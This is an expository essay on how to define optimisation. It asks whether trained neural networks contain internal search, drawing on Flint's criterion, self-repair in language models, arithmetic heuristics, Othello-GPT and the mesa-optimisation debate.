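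*Retargetability* is the degree to which a microscopic change can give a system a new target while leaving it equally capable. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change would make the ball roll to a different place. Giving a tree leaves of another shape would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that if a change can replace a system's target but preserve its robustness, the system may be something like an agent. Wentworth's retargetable search would be highly retargetable in this sense because it takes its goal as an input.

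Because of duality, Flint gives up on asking which part of a system is the optimiser. Filan's second counterexample was his own liver. Without it he could not earn money, so his bank balance would be far lower, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system that moves towards a high balance. The liver is necessary for this, but he sees no general way to say which part is doing the optimising. He compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

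This only partly answers Filan, who was asking what the liver optimises. He is willing to say that it "sort of optimises" some aspects of digestion. He also wanted a definition that someone could check by reading a program's code, to avoid running a dangerous program. But Flint's criterion is about how a whole system behaves, which one normally has to test by disturbing the system or simulating a disturbance.

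The criterion does handle a later puzzle of Filan's. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024) argues that the definition Filan had criticised in 2018 also misses real optimisers. It adapts a thought experiment in which a person chooses to do something that would have happened anyway. In one version, a robot pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley while a second robot stands ready to take over if the first fails. Removing the first robot would not change where the ball ends up, so by that definition the robot is not optimising. Flint can count the valley, the ball and both robots as one optimising system.

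Flint places optimising systems between two other classes. The wider class contains all AI systems, including a face-recognition network, which he does not regard as an optimising system. The narrower class contains goal-directed agents, such as a robot whose goal is to have a ball in a certain place. His example for the middle class is a tree, which is not an AI system, so the classes nest only if everything that is not AI is left out. The square-root program would be a better example, if it counts as AI.

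### How improbable the outcome is

Demski starts from a measure of optimisation in bits, $-\log_2 p$, taken from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky calls this measure *optimisation power*, and $p$ is the probability that an outcome at least as high in the agent's preferences as the actual one would have occurred without any optimisation.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the chance of doing at least that well is 2 in 8, which corresponds to 2 bits of optimisation.

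Yudkowsky's measure and Flint's criterion can give different results for the same object. Suppose somebody wants a ball at the bottom of a valley, and the bottom takes up a thousandth of the valley's area. A ball there scores about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure whether it rolled there, somebody glued it there or a robot is guarding it. Flint's criterion distinguishes these cases because it depends on what happens after a push.

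Yudkowsky comes close to Flint's idea when he explains that a coin that always lands heads doesn't *want* to land heads, because it is simpler to say that it always does. He thinks it is useful to call something an optimiser when people can disturb it and cannot predict its next steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. He adds that this depends on what the observer knows. Filan rejects such tests for that reason, since anyone who has a program's code can calculate every step, and the program would then no longer count as an optimiser.

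### Attempts at a formal theory

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. If there are three equally likely outcomes, getting the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that also accounts for how good the outcomes are, using a utility function to give each one a number. These numbers have an arbitrary zero point and scale, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a good measure should not depend on the choice of zero point or scale.

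One attempt measures utility from the worst possible outcome, so adding a catastrophe to the list of outcomes changes the score even if it has no chance of happening. Another, based on work by Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities, but multiplying all the utilities by ten also multiplies the number of bits by ten. A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), formally defines the desired properties and shows that no measure can have them all. It also describes a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that relaxes one of them. Using only a ranking also causes problems when a system passes through many states over time. According to *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), one can then pick out something like the worst or the middle state along the way, but cannot add the states up.

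The probabilities are another difficulty. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter pointed out that the score depends heavily on what would have happened by default, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thought that working out this default was essentially the whole problem. Another objected that nothing would count as an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Alex Altair, who has worked on formal definitions of optimisation, replied that Yudkowsky was measuring optimisation, not defining it, much as length measures an object without defining what an object is. Altair defines optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering, which is close to Flint's definition but uses a ranking in place of a single target set.

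Flint's idea conflicts with physics when stated exactly. He asks for a closed system, but the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different complete states of a closed system never merge into one, and a large set of complete states can't shrink to a small one. When the ball settles at the bottom of the valley, information about where it started survives in the heat it left in the ground and the air. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) deals with this by dividing the world into an agent, the part the agent optimises and everything else. Entropy, a measure of disorder, can fall in the optimised part as long as it does not fall overall, for example because the agent releases waste heat.

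So the target set has to be small in the variables that matter, such as the ball's position, and someone has to choose those variables. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, study a kind of entropy that avoids part of this choice, because it applies to a single physical state and doesn't require choosing which large-scale quantities to track. But it does not identify which part of the world is being optimised. Flint had a related worry, that every optimising system eventually runs down, and suggested assuming an outside power supply or setting a time limit.

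### Time, one-shot solvers and attractors

Some readers objected that Flint's definition needs a process in time, while the problem of finding the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ smallest is defined without reference to time. For example, a program can minimise $(x-3)^2$ by working out the slope, $2(x-3)$, setting it to zero and solving for $x = 3$, without ever holding an estimate and improving it.

Any computer that runs this program starts in one state and finishes in another, so the program easily meets the requirement of change over time. It has more trouble with persistence, because if someone corrupts the formula for the slope halfway through, the program gives a wrong answer and nothing corrects it. Programs that plainly search have the same problem. A route planner that scores 1,000 routes and returns the best one counts as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but if someone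 overwrites one of the scores just before the planner compares them, it may return a terrible route. The ball in the valley is the reverse case, since it recovers from a push but doesn't search.

A one-shot solver can be part of an optimising system. For example, a missile that calculates its course from scratch every second will correct an error in one calculation with the next. Excluding the solver on its own from the definition is reasonable if the aim is to find systems that push the world towards an outcome. The exclusion is harder to accept given the essay's aim of explaining what makes an algorithm an optimisation algorithm.

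Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a review of Flint's essay that his definition adds little to existing mathematics. Dynamical systems theory, the study of how states change over time, already has the concept of an attractor, a set of states that nearby states move towards. Flint acknowledges the connection. Kosoy also argues that his clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that remains in its basin will reach the target anyway. She is right about the square-root program, because overwriting the estimate with 3 has the same effect as starting at 3. The clause matters only when a disturbance changes something that the description of the state leaves out, such as the step size.

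Counting every attractor as an optimiser also includes very simple systems, such as a metal bar that is hot at one end and evens out its temperature from almost any starting pattern. Even adding a hundred unused variables that a program resets to zero on each step would make the program look more impressive, because this greatly enlarges the basin without enlarging the target set. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research wiki on the theory of agents, accepts that attractors are optimisers, but considers them boring and treats agents as the more interesting cases. It also notes that the field has no accepted formal definition of optimisation.

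Kosoy thinks the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas a ball settles at a particular point only when it is in a valley. Without that distinction, she argues, pandemics and runaway global warming would count as the same kind of risk as AI. She also prefers a graded scale of outcomes to a fixed target set. Flint's example of a person earning money supports this preference, since he concedes that a bank balance has no upper limit.

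Flint's three measures partly address this. The ball and the robot are both attractors in the mathematical sense, but they differ greatly in what they can withstand and how easily someone could give them a new target. These differences are useful to know, but an engineer could measure all of them in a robot without learning whether it searches.

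## Why robustness does not reveal a network's algorithm

Imagine a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and a robot that has to reach cell 5. At every step a small network inside the robot receives the number of the present cell and outputs left, right or stay. Training could have produced any of three programs:

- The *table* lists a move for each cell: right in cells 1 to 4, stay in cell 5.
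- The *rule* stores a number, $g = 5$, and steps towards it. It outputs right if the cell's number is below $g$, left if it is above and stay if they are equal.
- The *planner* stores a goal, cell 5, and a map of which cells adjoin. At every step it lists the routes from the present cell to the goal, counts their moves and makes the first move of the shortest.

Only the planner searches, but all three programs take the robot from cell 1 through 2, 3 and 4 to 5, and all three get it to cell 5 from any other cell. If someone carries the robot from cell 4 back to cell 2, it heads right again under all three programs. Each program has a basin of five cells and a target set of one cell, so all three meet Flint's criterion equally well.

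Retargetability is a better test because it separates the table from the rule and the planner, although it does not separate the rule from the planner. To send the robot to cell 2 instead, someone has to change four entries in the table (cell 2 from right to stay, cells 3 and 4 from right to left, and cell 5 from stay to left), but only one number in the rule or the planner. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, moving the target from the far end to cell 2 would take 999 changed entries in the table and still only one changed number in the other two programs. However, a larger table could also be retargeted by changing one number. It would have 25 entries, with a list of five moves for each possible target, and a number that selects the list. This program would still only look up moves.

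### A ring with a blocked link

If we join cell 5 to cell 1 to make the corridor a ring, and update the planner's map to match, all three programs still reach cell 5 from every cell, although from cell 1 the planner takes one move and the other two take four. If someone then blocks one of the links and marks the block on the planner's map, the programs can differ in whether they reach cell 5.

| Blocked link | Starts from which the rule fails | Where it gets stuck | Most moves the planner needs |
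|---|---|---|---|
| 5–1 | None | Nowhere | 4 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2–3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the block lies between cells 3 and 4. From cell 1, the rule moves the robot right to cell 3, where the robot pushes against the block forever because 3 is less than 5. The original table makes the same moves and fails in the same places. The planner goes directly from cell 1 to cell 5. A block between cells 5 and 1 restores the old corridor, so the rule works again.

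The planner succeeds only because it has the new map. With the map of the old corridor, it would find only one route from cell 1, which goes through the block, and it would get stuck where the rule does. Success also doesn't prove that the robot has a planner. A robot could start by walking right and turn round whenever it hits a block, until it reaches the target. It would need no map, would have to remember only which way it is going, and would reach the target in every one of these rings. With the link between 3 and 4 blocked, it takes five moves from cell 1 and the planner takes one, but the criterion as Flint states it does not count moves.

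### What counts as the system

The robots pass only if the system includes the corridor. During one forward pass, a single run from input to output, the network alone takes in a cell number and outputs a move, and nothing converges on anything. The loop that corrects errors runs through the corridor, where the robot moves and the network then receives a new cell number. Flint's face-recognition network also doesn't converge on anything during a single forward pass.

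A program that searches can lack this loop. Suppose the planner works out its whole route once, in cell 1, and the robot then makes the four moves to the right without checking where it is. If someone moves it from cell 3 back to cell 2, it makes its two remaining moves and stops in cell 4. Like the route planner with an overwritten score, this robot searches but fails the criterion. The table passes because the robot consults it at every step. The robot therefore recovers in the corridor because it rereads its position, whether the network then searches for a move or looks one up.

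Some networks have their own loop, in which they feed their output or internal state back in. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a network to reproduce 2,000 images of handwritten digits. When they gave it a new digit, one pass could return an image much like the input. When they kept feeding the output back in until it stopped changing, they got one of the training images. The network meets the criterion only when it is run as a loop, although its weights are the same in a single pass.

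After settling the boundary, an analyst still has to choose which variables describe the system. So far only the robot's position has varied. Flint insists on describing the whole physical system, including the computer's memory, so the stored numbers can be disturbed too. If $g$ changes from 5 to 2, the rule sends the robot to cell 2 from everywhere, and so does the planner if its goal changes in the same way. If one entry in the table changes, so that cell 3 now gives left, a robot that starts in any of the first three cells ends up moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3, but one that starts in cell 4 still reaches cell 5. The table is the least sophisticated of the three programs, yet it keeps the most of its original basin when a stored number is changed.

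The choice of target set can change the result for the same robot. In the ring with the link between 3 and 4 blocked, the rule takes the robot to cell 3 from the first three cells and to cell 5 from the other two. If the target is cell 5, the basin is two cells. If the target set is cells 3 and 5, the basin is the whole ring and the robot passes. In the extreme case, someone could declare whatever a system ended up doing to be its target, just as one can give a brick a behavioural objective. *Defining optimization* doesn't consider this a serious threat, but accepts that a good definition must handle it. *The ground of optimization* is inconsistent about the satellite, first excluding it and then offering a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that loops stably through states that are all in the target set.

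A time limit can also change a program's basin. From cell 1 of the original corridor, every program needs four moves, so a limit of three removes that cell from every basin. In the ring with the link between 3 and 4 blocked, the planner and the robot that turns round at blocks both succeed from all five cells when there is no limit. With a limit of three moves, the planner still succeeds from all five, but the other robot fails from cells 1 and 2.

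### Memories that recover

An associative memory is a network that restores a stored pattern from a damaged copy. In their main experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to reproduce 500 small photographs, until it made almost no error. They did not train it to repair damaged ones. But when they gave it a training photograph covered with noise or coloured squares and repeatedly fed its output back in, it often restored the original. Sometimes it produced a different but similar training photograph instead.

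The mathematics is short. Write $f$ for one pass through the network and $x^*$ for a stored photograph, so that $f(x^*) = x^*$. If $e$ is a small amount of damage, then

$$f(x^* + e) \approx x^* + Je,$$

where the matrix $J$ gives the slopes of $f$ at $x^*$. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which one pass stretches or shrinks the damage in certain directions. If all of them are smaller than 1 in size, repeated passes shrink the damage to nothing. Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked that this held for all 500 photographs. They also started the loop from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no endpoint other than the training photographs.

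The looped network therefore has a huge basin and a target set of 500 images, and it can recover from heavy damage, so it meets Flint's criterion almost ideally. But it only applies the same learned function repeatedly. It has no goal in the world, and its output affects nothing outside the computer unless someone connects it to something.

How robust such a memory looks depends on how much of the stored pattern the tester corrupts. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) reports tests on simulated networks of 200 to 800 units. With 30% of a pattern corrupted, the networks recovered it in 87% to 100% of runs. The success rate fell to half at 40% corruption for a lightly loaded memory, and at 38% for one holding twice as many patterns. The same memory would therefore look robust in a test at 30% corruption but probably not in one at 45%.

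According to *Neural Networks*, a memory of this kind needs strong feedback, because a layered network without it only passes information from input to output. Large language models, however, can sometimes recover from disruptions within a single forward pass.

### Networks that compensate for lost parts

A language model gives every possible next token, roughly a word or part of one, a score called a logit. Its layers build up these scores in sequence, each adding its output to a running total, so later layers can react to a change in an earlier one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport someone played. For each prompt, they disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gives on other prompts.

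When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top-scoring token. Some late layers of another type, which normally lower that token's score, also lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle of the network, where these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier team had suggested that such compensation comes from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain the compensation here.

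Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for self-repair on ordinary text by disabling single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They measured repair as the expected drop in the correct token's score minus the actual drop. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found repair in several families of models, but it was partial and erratic, ranging across tokens from almost none to more than the expected drop.

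Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a step that involves no backup. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Disabling a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left. How often this happens depends on how the head is disabled. For one head in a small model, on the tokens it helped most, Rushing and Nanda found the enlargement on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

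These networks are only partly robust, so they are weaker examples of false positives than the associative memories. Still, after a disturbance their outputs move back towards their earlier values, which are scores for tokens. Researchers can inspect every weight but disagree about how this happens.

The disagreement concerns GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name. The model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one on average, and disabling all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, attribute this to eight backup heads that do little in the intact model and take over when the main heads are disabled. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is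 a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to compensate were already counteracting the removed part and stop doing so once it is removed, so nothing takes over.

We can't tell a backup from a counterweight by how far the margin falls when we remove a head. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head adds 1.0 to the margin. A backup might add nothing while the head works and 0.7 once it is gone, so the margin falls from 1.0 to 0.7. Or a counterweight might always subtract 0.7 times whatever the head adds, so the pair contributes 0.3 to the intact model and nothing after the removal. The margin falls by 0.3 in both cases.

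Gong and colleagues also froze the suspected backups at their normal outputs while the main heads were disabled, and the margin dropped sharply. This shows that the backups' response matters, but the result fits both accounts. In the invented example, freezing either the backup or the counterweight lowers the margin by a further 0.7.

Weakening the head by degrees is more informative. If someone halves its output, the counterweight predicts a fall of 0.15, while a backup that stays silent until the head has almost gone predicts a fall of 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues did something similar in four larger models that judged whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer, and set the signal in those neurons to a dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and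 −1 gives the signal of the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed with the dose roughly along a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of 0 and $\gamma$ is the slope. For 52 of these components $\gamma$ was negative, which makes them counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

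The straight lines are evidence against a switch that turns on after damage, at least for these components. They do not show that all self-repair works without such a switch. Ahmad and colleagues tested the four larger models on only one task, read the answer at a single token, and claim a straight line only for doses between −1 and 1.

### From trajectories to algorithms

The corridor example supports a general argument:

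1. Flint's criterion concerns trajectories. Once someone has fixed the boundary, variables, target set, disturbances and time limit, the verdict depends only on where the system goes from each start and after each disturbance.
2. Two systems that reach the target from the same starts and after the same disturbances therefore get the same verdict.
3. Different algorithms can do this, as the table, the rule and the planner do in the corridor.
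4. So the verdict cannot fix the algorithm.

If the configuration includes the robot's memory, the planner and the table follow different trajectories, because only the planner's memory ever holds a list of routes. But the criterion does not depend on what the memory held on the way to the target.

A better reply is that the corridor is too easy, and that a varied enough set of disturbances would distinguish the programs. The ring supports this, since blocking a link exposed the rule. Kosoy's requirement that an agent cope with many worlds, without being told which one it is in, is a similar idea. Varying the world also makes tables large, as in the town with 1,000 road junctions. A table needs an entry for every combination of position, target and blocked link, which means $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ entries in the five-cell ring and a million in a ring of 100 cells. If a network too small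 to store a million moves succeeds in all these cases, it isn't using a plain table.

It could still be using a short rule. The robot that turns round at blocks handles every target and every blocked link, and its program is shorter than the planner's. *E. coli* bacteria find food with a similarly simple rule, which Wentworth describes in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If a sugar cube is dropped anywhere in a tray of them, they soon converge on it, even if they have never been in that tray before. They do this without a map and without comparing routes.

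A tester could expose the turning robot with a time limit, because it wastes moves. But a table of the best moves would still pass, and a better rule might too. The tester can try only finitely many situations, so some table gives the planner's answer in all of them. More tests rule out particular alternatives and make the remaining tables larger, but they never leave the planner as the only possibility unless the tester has some other reason to exclude the rest.

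Research on the "agent structure problem" looks for such a reason. *Agent structure problem* describes it as a pre-formal conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) recasts it as the question of under what conditions filtering a class of systems for agent-like behaviour leaves systems built like agents. Because the conjecture is only about what is probable, a few lookup tables that behave like agents do not refute it. Other counterexamples are harder to dismiss as artificial. In the discussion of Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), a commenter suggested a virus that spreads through a large population and steers everyone towards coughing, without choosing anything for its consequences. The commenter did not claim that the example refuted the conjecture,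 and added that one might say that something that does choose things for their consequences must have built the virus.

Disturbances inside the network can tell apart programs that no obstacle in the corridor would separate. The half-strength signal helped to separate two explanations of self-repair in this way. In the ring, a tester could edit the planner's map so that it wrongly shows the link between cells 3 and 4 as blocked. The planner would then turn the robot left in cell 3, although the way to the right is open. The rule has no map to edit. But the tester must first find the map among the network's activations, and the criterion doesn't help with that.

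Some purposes don't require knowing the algorithm. The criterion shows that carrying the robot back down the corridor won't keep it out of cell 5, whichever program it runs. Tests in the ring show that a block between cells 4 and 5 will stop some robots but not others. An engineer can measure basins like these for a trained network in its surroundings, and find out which kinds of interference will stop it, without understanding its activations. The same measurements help to decide which networks' internals to examine first. A robot that takes the shortest way round every new block, as soon as it receives a new map, is a much better candidate for containing a planner than one that stops at the first block.

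## Heuristic systems that produce optimised behaviour

The table and the rule in the corridor are both heuristic systems because neither lists routes and compares them. A trained network of this kind can combine thousands of rules, each only roughly right. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that predicts a language model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. Suppose a model has to judge whether 3 kilometres is longer than 500 metres. The heuristic "kilometres are longer than metres" gives the right answer here, but the wrong one if the second distance is 5,000 metres. Converting both distances to metres always works, so it isn't a heuristic in this sense.

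A network that did the conversion would still not be searching, because it would work out one answer by a fixed procedure, as Gauss–Jordan elimination does. Whether a network searches is therefore a separate question from whether it uses rough rules or an exact method, and a heuristic system may use either kind of method.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* uses a broader definition, under which a heuristic is any local, simple and interpretable function that a network has learned, and later layers build on the results of earlier ones. A network made of such heuristics could still perform search. A computer processor is also made of simple local functions, its logic gates, and it can run a chess engine that compares millions of positions. Researchers who find simple rules inside a network therefore still have to work out what those rules do in combination.

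### Direct and amortised optimisation

Rules can produce answers as good as a search would find if training fitted them to such answers. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes this as the difference between two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser works out each answer afresh. Given a problem $x$, it looks for

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y U(x, y),$$

the answer that scores highest on some objective. An amortised optimiser learns from a collection of problems $x_i$ with good answers $y_i$. Training chooses the weights

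$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f_\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer is from the good one. After that, the network answers a new problem by computing $f_{\phi^*}(x)$ once, and it need not maximise anything while it does so.

The name refers to spreading the initial computation over many uses. In an invented example, a route planner takes 10 seconds to find a route and a trained network takes 0.01 seconds. Producing 100,000 solved examples to train the network takes the planner a million seconds. Leaving aside the training time itself, using the network instead of the planner saves that much time after about 100,000 new routes.

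A direct optimiser can search further when it has more time, so a chess program that works this way needs only the rules and a lot of computation to play very well. An amortised player would have to train on millions of games, and its play in unfamiliar positions depends on how well it generalises from them. Many systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. The Go program AlphaGo uses learned judgements to choose where its search begins and to estimate the value of positions without playing them out. Millidge thinks people combine them too, much as Hubinger suggested on AXRP.

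A network trained to copy a planner's answers might do so with rules or by planning, so we can't tell from its training alone how it works inside. Millidge frames the question of mesa-optimisers as whether training an amortised optimiser can create a direct optimiser within it. He thinks a powerful direct optimiser is hard to build in current architectures, because a forward pass has a fixed length and search usually needs many repeated steps. But he notes that a language model can pass information from one forward pass to the next through the text it writes, so a search could extend over many passes.

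### How language models do arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had learned from general text, with no extra training on arithmetic. Using activation patching on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of its performance on problems it got right. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position in the text, and the later layers work out the answer there. Each of these layers adds up the effects of thousands of units, called neurons:

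$$\text{output} = \sum_n a_n(x)\, v_n.$$

Here $a_n(x)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to the problem, and $v_n$ is a fixed vector that can raise the scores of particular answers. The model needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, to answer correctly.

One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the 31 numbers in that range. If a second neuron favoured results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get both boosts. A third that favoured results from 140 to 160 would put 158, the correct answer, ahead of the others. The second and third neurons are invented, but Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons with patterns like these, and classified 91% of the most important ones. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

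They then disabled the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29% from an initial 95% on problems that fitted the type, and by less on other problems. In another model, they identified the neurons whose patterns matched each problem. Disabling 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they checked.

These tests show that the heuristic neurons affect the model's answers on the problems where they should. The tests explain the model's mistakes less well. Problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than problems it got right, but they would have matched fewer if the mistakes came from missing rules. The neurons gave the correct answer only slightly less support on the problems the model got wrong.

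Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a rival account, based partly on the same models. They found that the models represent a number $a$ by its place on a line and on several circles:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

On the circle with $T = 10$, a number's position depends only on its last digit. To add 26 and 68, the model would go 6 steps round the circle and then 8 more, ending at 4, the last digit of 94. This is the "clock" method, which Nanda and colleagues first proposed for much smaller networks and Zhong and colleagues later named. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activations with values calculated from this formula, they raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. But they couldn't isolate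 the step that combines the two numbers, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in one model, GPT-J, the middle layers build a representation of the sum and later layers turn it into an answer. A neuron that reads the circle with $T = 10$ could easily look like a heuristic for results ending in 8. Their account would also help explain how the model combines the two numbers, which the bag of heuristics leaves out. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 depends on something having combined them, at least roughly.

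A follow-up gives stronger evidence that the neurons matter than that they are heuristics. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and looked for neurons that mattered in all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. However, the model had already computed the answer in the successful run, so the copied activations may have just carried that answer across. The neurons' roles also varied between forms. In the largest model,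 on average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three.

The models don't test candidate answers under either account, for example by checking whether 158 + 68 makes 226. Their last step is a bit like a search, since it gives every possible answer a score and usually picks one with a high score. But the scores are the output of learned rules or of a calculation, and the models have no separate standard for judging the candidates. If scoring a fixed list of answers were enough to make a system an optimiser, every image classifier would be one. The dispute over arithmetic is therefore about which non-search method the models use.

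### Rules in an Othello-playing network

Othello-GPT is a small language model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, in which a player captures a line of the opponent's pieces by enclosing it at both ends. It learned from sequences of random legal moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. Researchers can read the state of the board from its activations with simple probes, and editing those activations changes the moves it predicts. The model first computes the state of the board, then uses it to determine which moves are legal.

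Lin and colleagues found single neurons that follow explicit rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that responds when a player has just moved on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule is often right, because a move on A4 may capture the pieces next to it. But it doesn't check whether D4 is occupied. If D4 is empty, the pieces on B4 and C4 aren't enclosed and the rule gives the wrong result, so other parts of the network have to correct it.

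Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each one, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained over 70% of the variation in the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced neurons like these with the trees fitted to them, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons did much more damage.

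Next, Singh and colleagues disabled the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where it was legal for another reason. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the first group, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal, as Singh and colleagues also conclude.

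*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* found a circuit in the attention layers that copies each piece's colour from earlier moves, which may be one of these other mechanisms. The paper also tested and disproved a theory of how the network computes which pieces flip. It describes the results as possible "mild evidence" against explaining the network through the rules of individual neurons.

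Othello-GPT's training gave it little pressure to learn to search, because it was not trained to win and a network can tell whether a move is legal without considering what happens afterwards. It shows that a network can have a detailed internal model of its world without using that model to plan, but it tells us little about networks that learn to choose good moves.

### The grandmaster with one second

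*Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that such networks might instead work like a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster can't work through a tree of possible continuations and has to rely on heuristics. But years of play, including many careful searches, shaped those heuristics, so the quick decision approximates the result of a search. With a little more time, the grandmaster might examine a few moves and skip others because the position is familiar.

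According to the post, trained networks probably work like this, mixing heuristics with fragments of different search procedures. A search repeats the same operation many times, but an ordinary feed-forward network uses each layer only once. To repeat a step, it would need copies of it in several layers, which is an inefficient use of weights. If so, there would be no separate optimiser module, and no clear point at which a network started to optimise. The argument is weaker for recurrent networks, which reuse their layers, and according to the post it would have to be rethought for them.

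The post makes several predictions:

- Networks that solve problems usually left to optimisation programs will not do it by applying one procedure over and over.
- General-purpose language models such as GPT-3 will play chess mostly by refined heuristics, without calling an internal optimiser.
- Such a model will use different circuits for chess and Go, although the same tree search could play both.

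The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a strong chess network represents future moves and, in some positions, depends on those representations. This is evidence against the network using heuristics alone, but it is consistent with a mixture of heuristics and fragments of search. The study doesn't test the second prediction, because the network plays only chess.

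For the third, the arithmetic results are only an analogy. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were specific to that operation, which fits the idea of separate circuits for related tasks. Naganna and colleagues found the same neurons in all three forms of a problem, which shows that a model can also reuse a circuit widely, though only for the same calculation in different notation. A proper test would compare one model's circuits for chess with its circuits for Go.

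The predictions are more useful than the general picture behind them because they are easier to disprove. Almost any finding short of a textbook search algorithm would fit "a mixture of heuristics and fragments of search". But finding one part of a network that evaluates options for many different tasks would disprove the claim that no separate module exists.

### Does training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument is that training favours compact algorithms, and a search can be much shorter than the rules it replaces. This is a reason to expect a trained network to be more than a collection of separate heuristics. Wentworth goes further and thinks one can probably rule out "a spread of situationally-activated computations", because an explicit search with a simple objective is much more compact.

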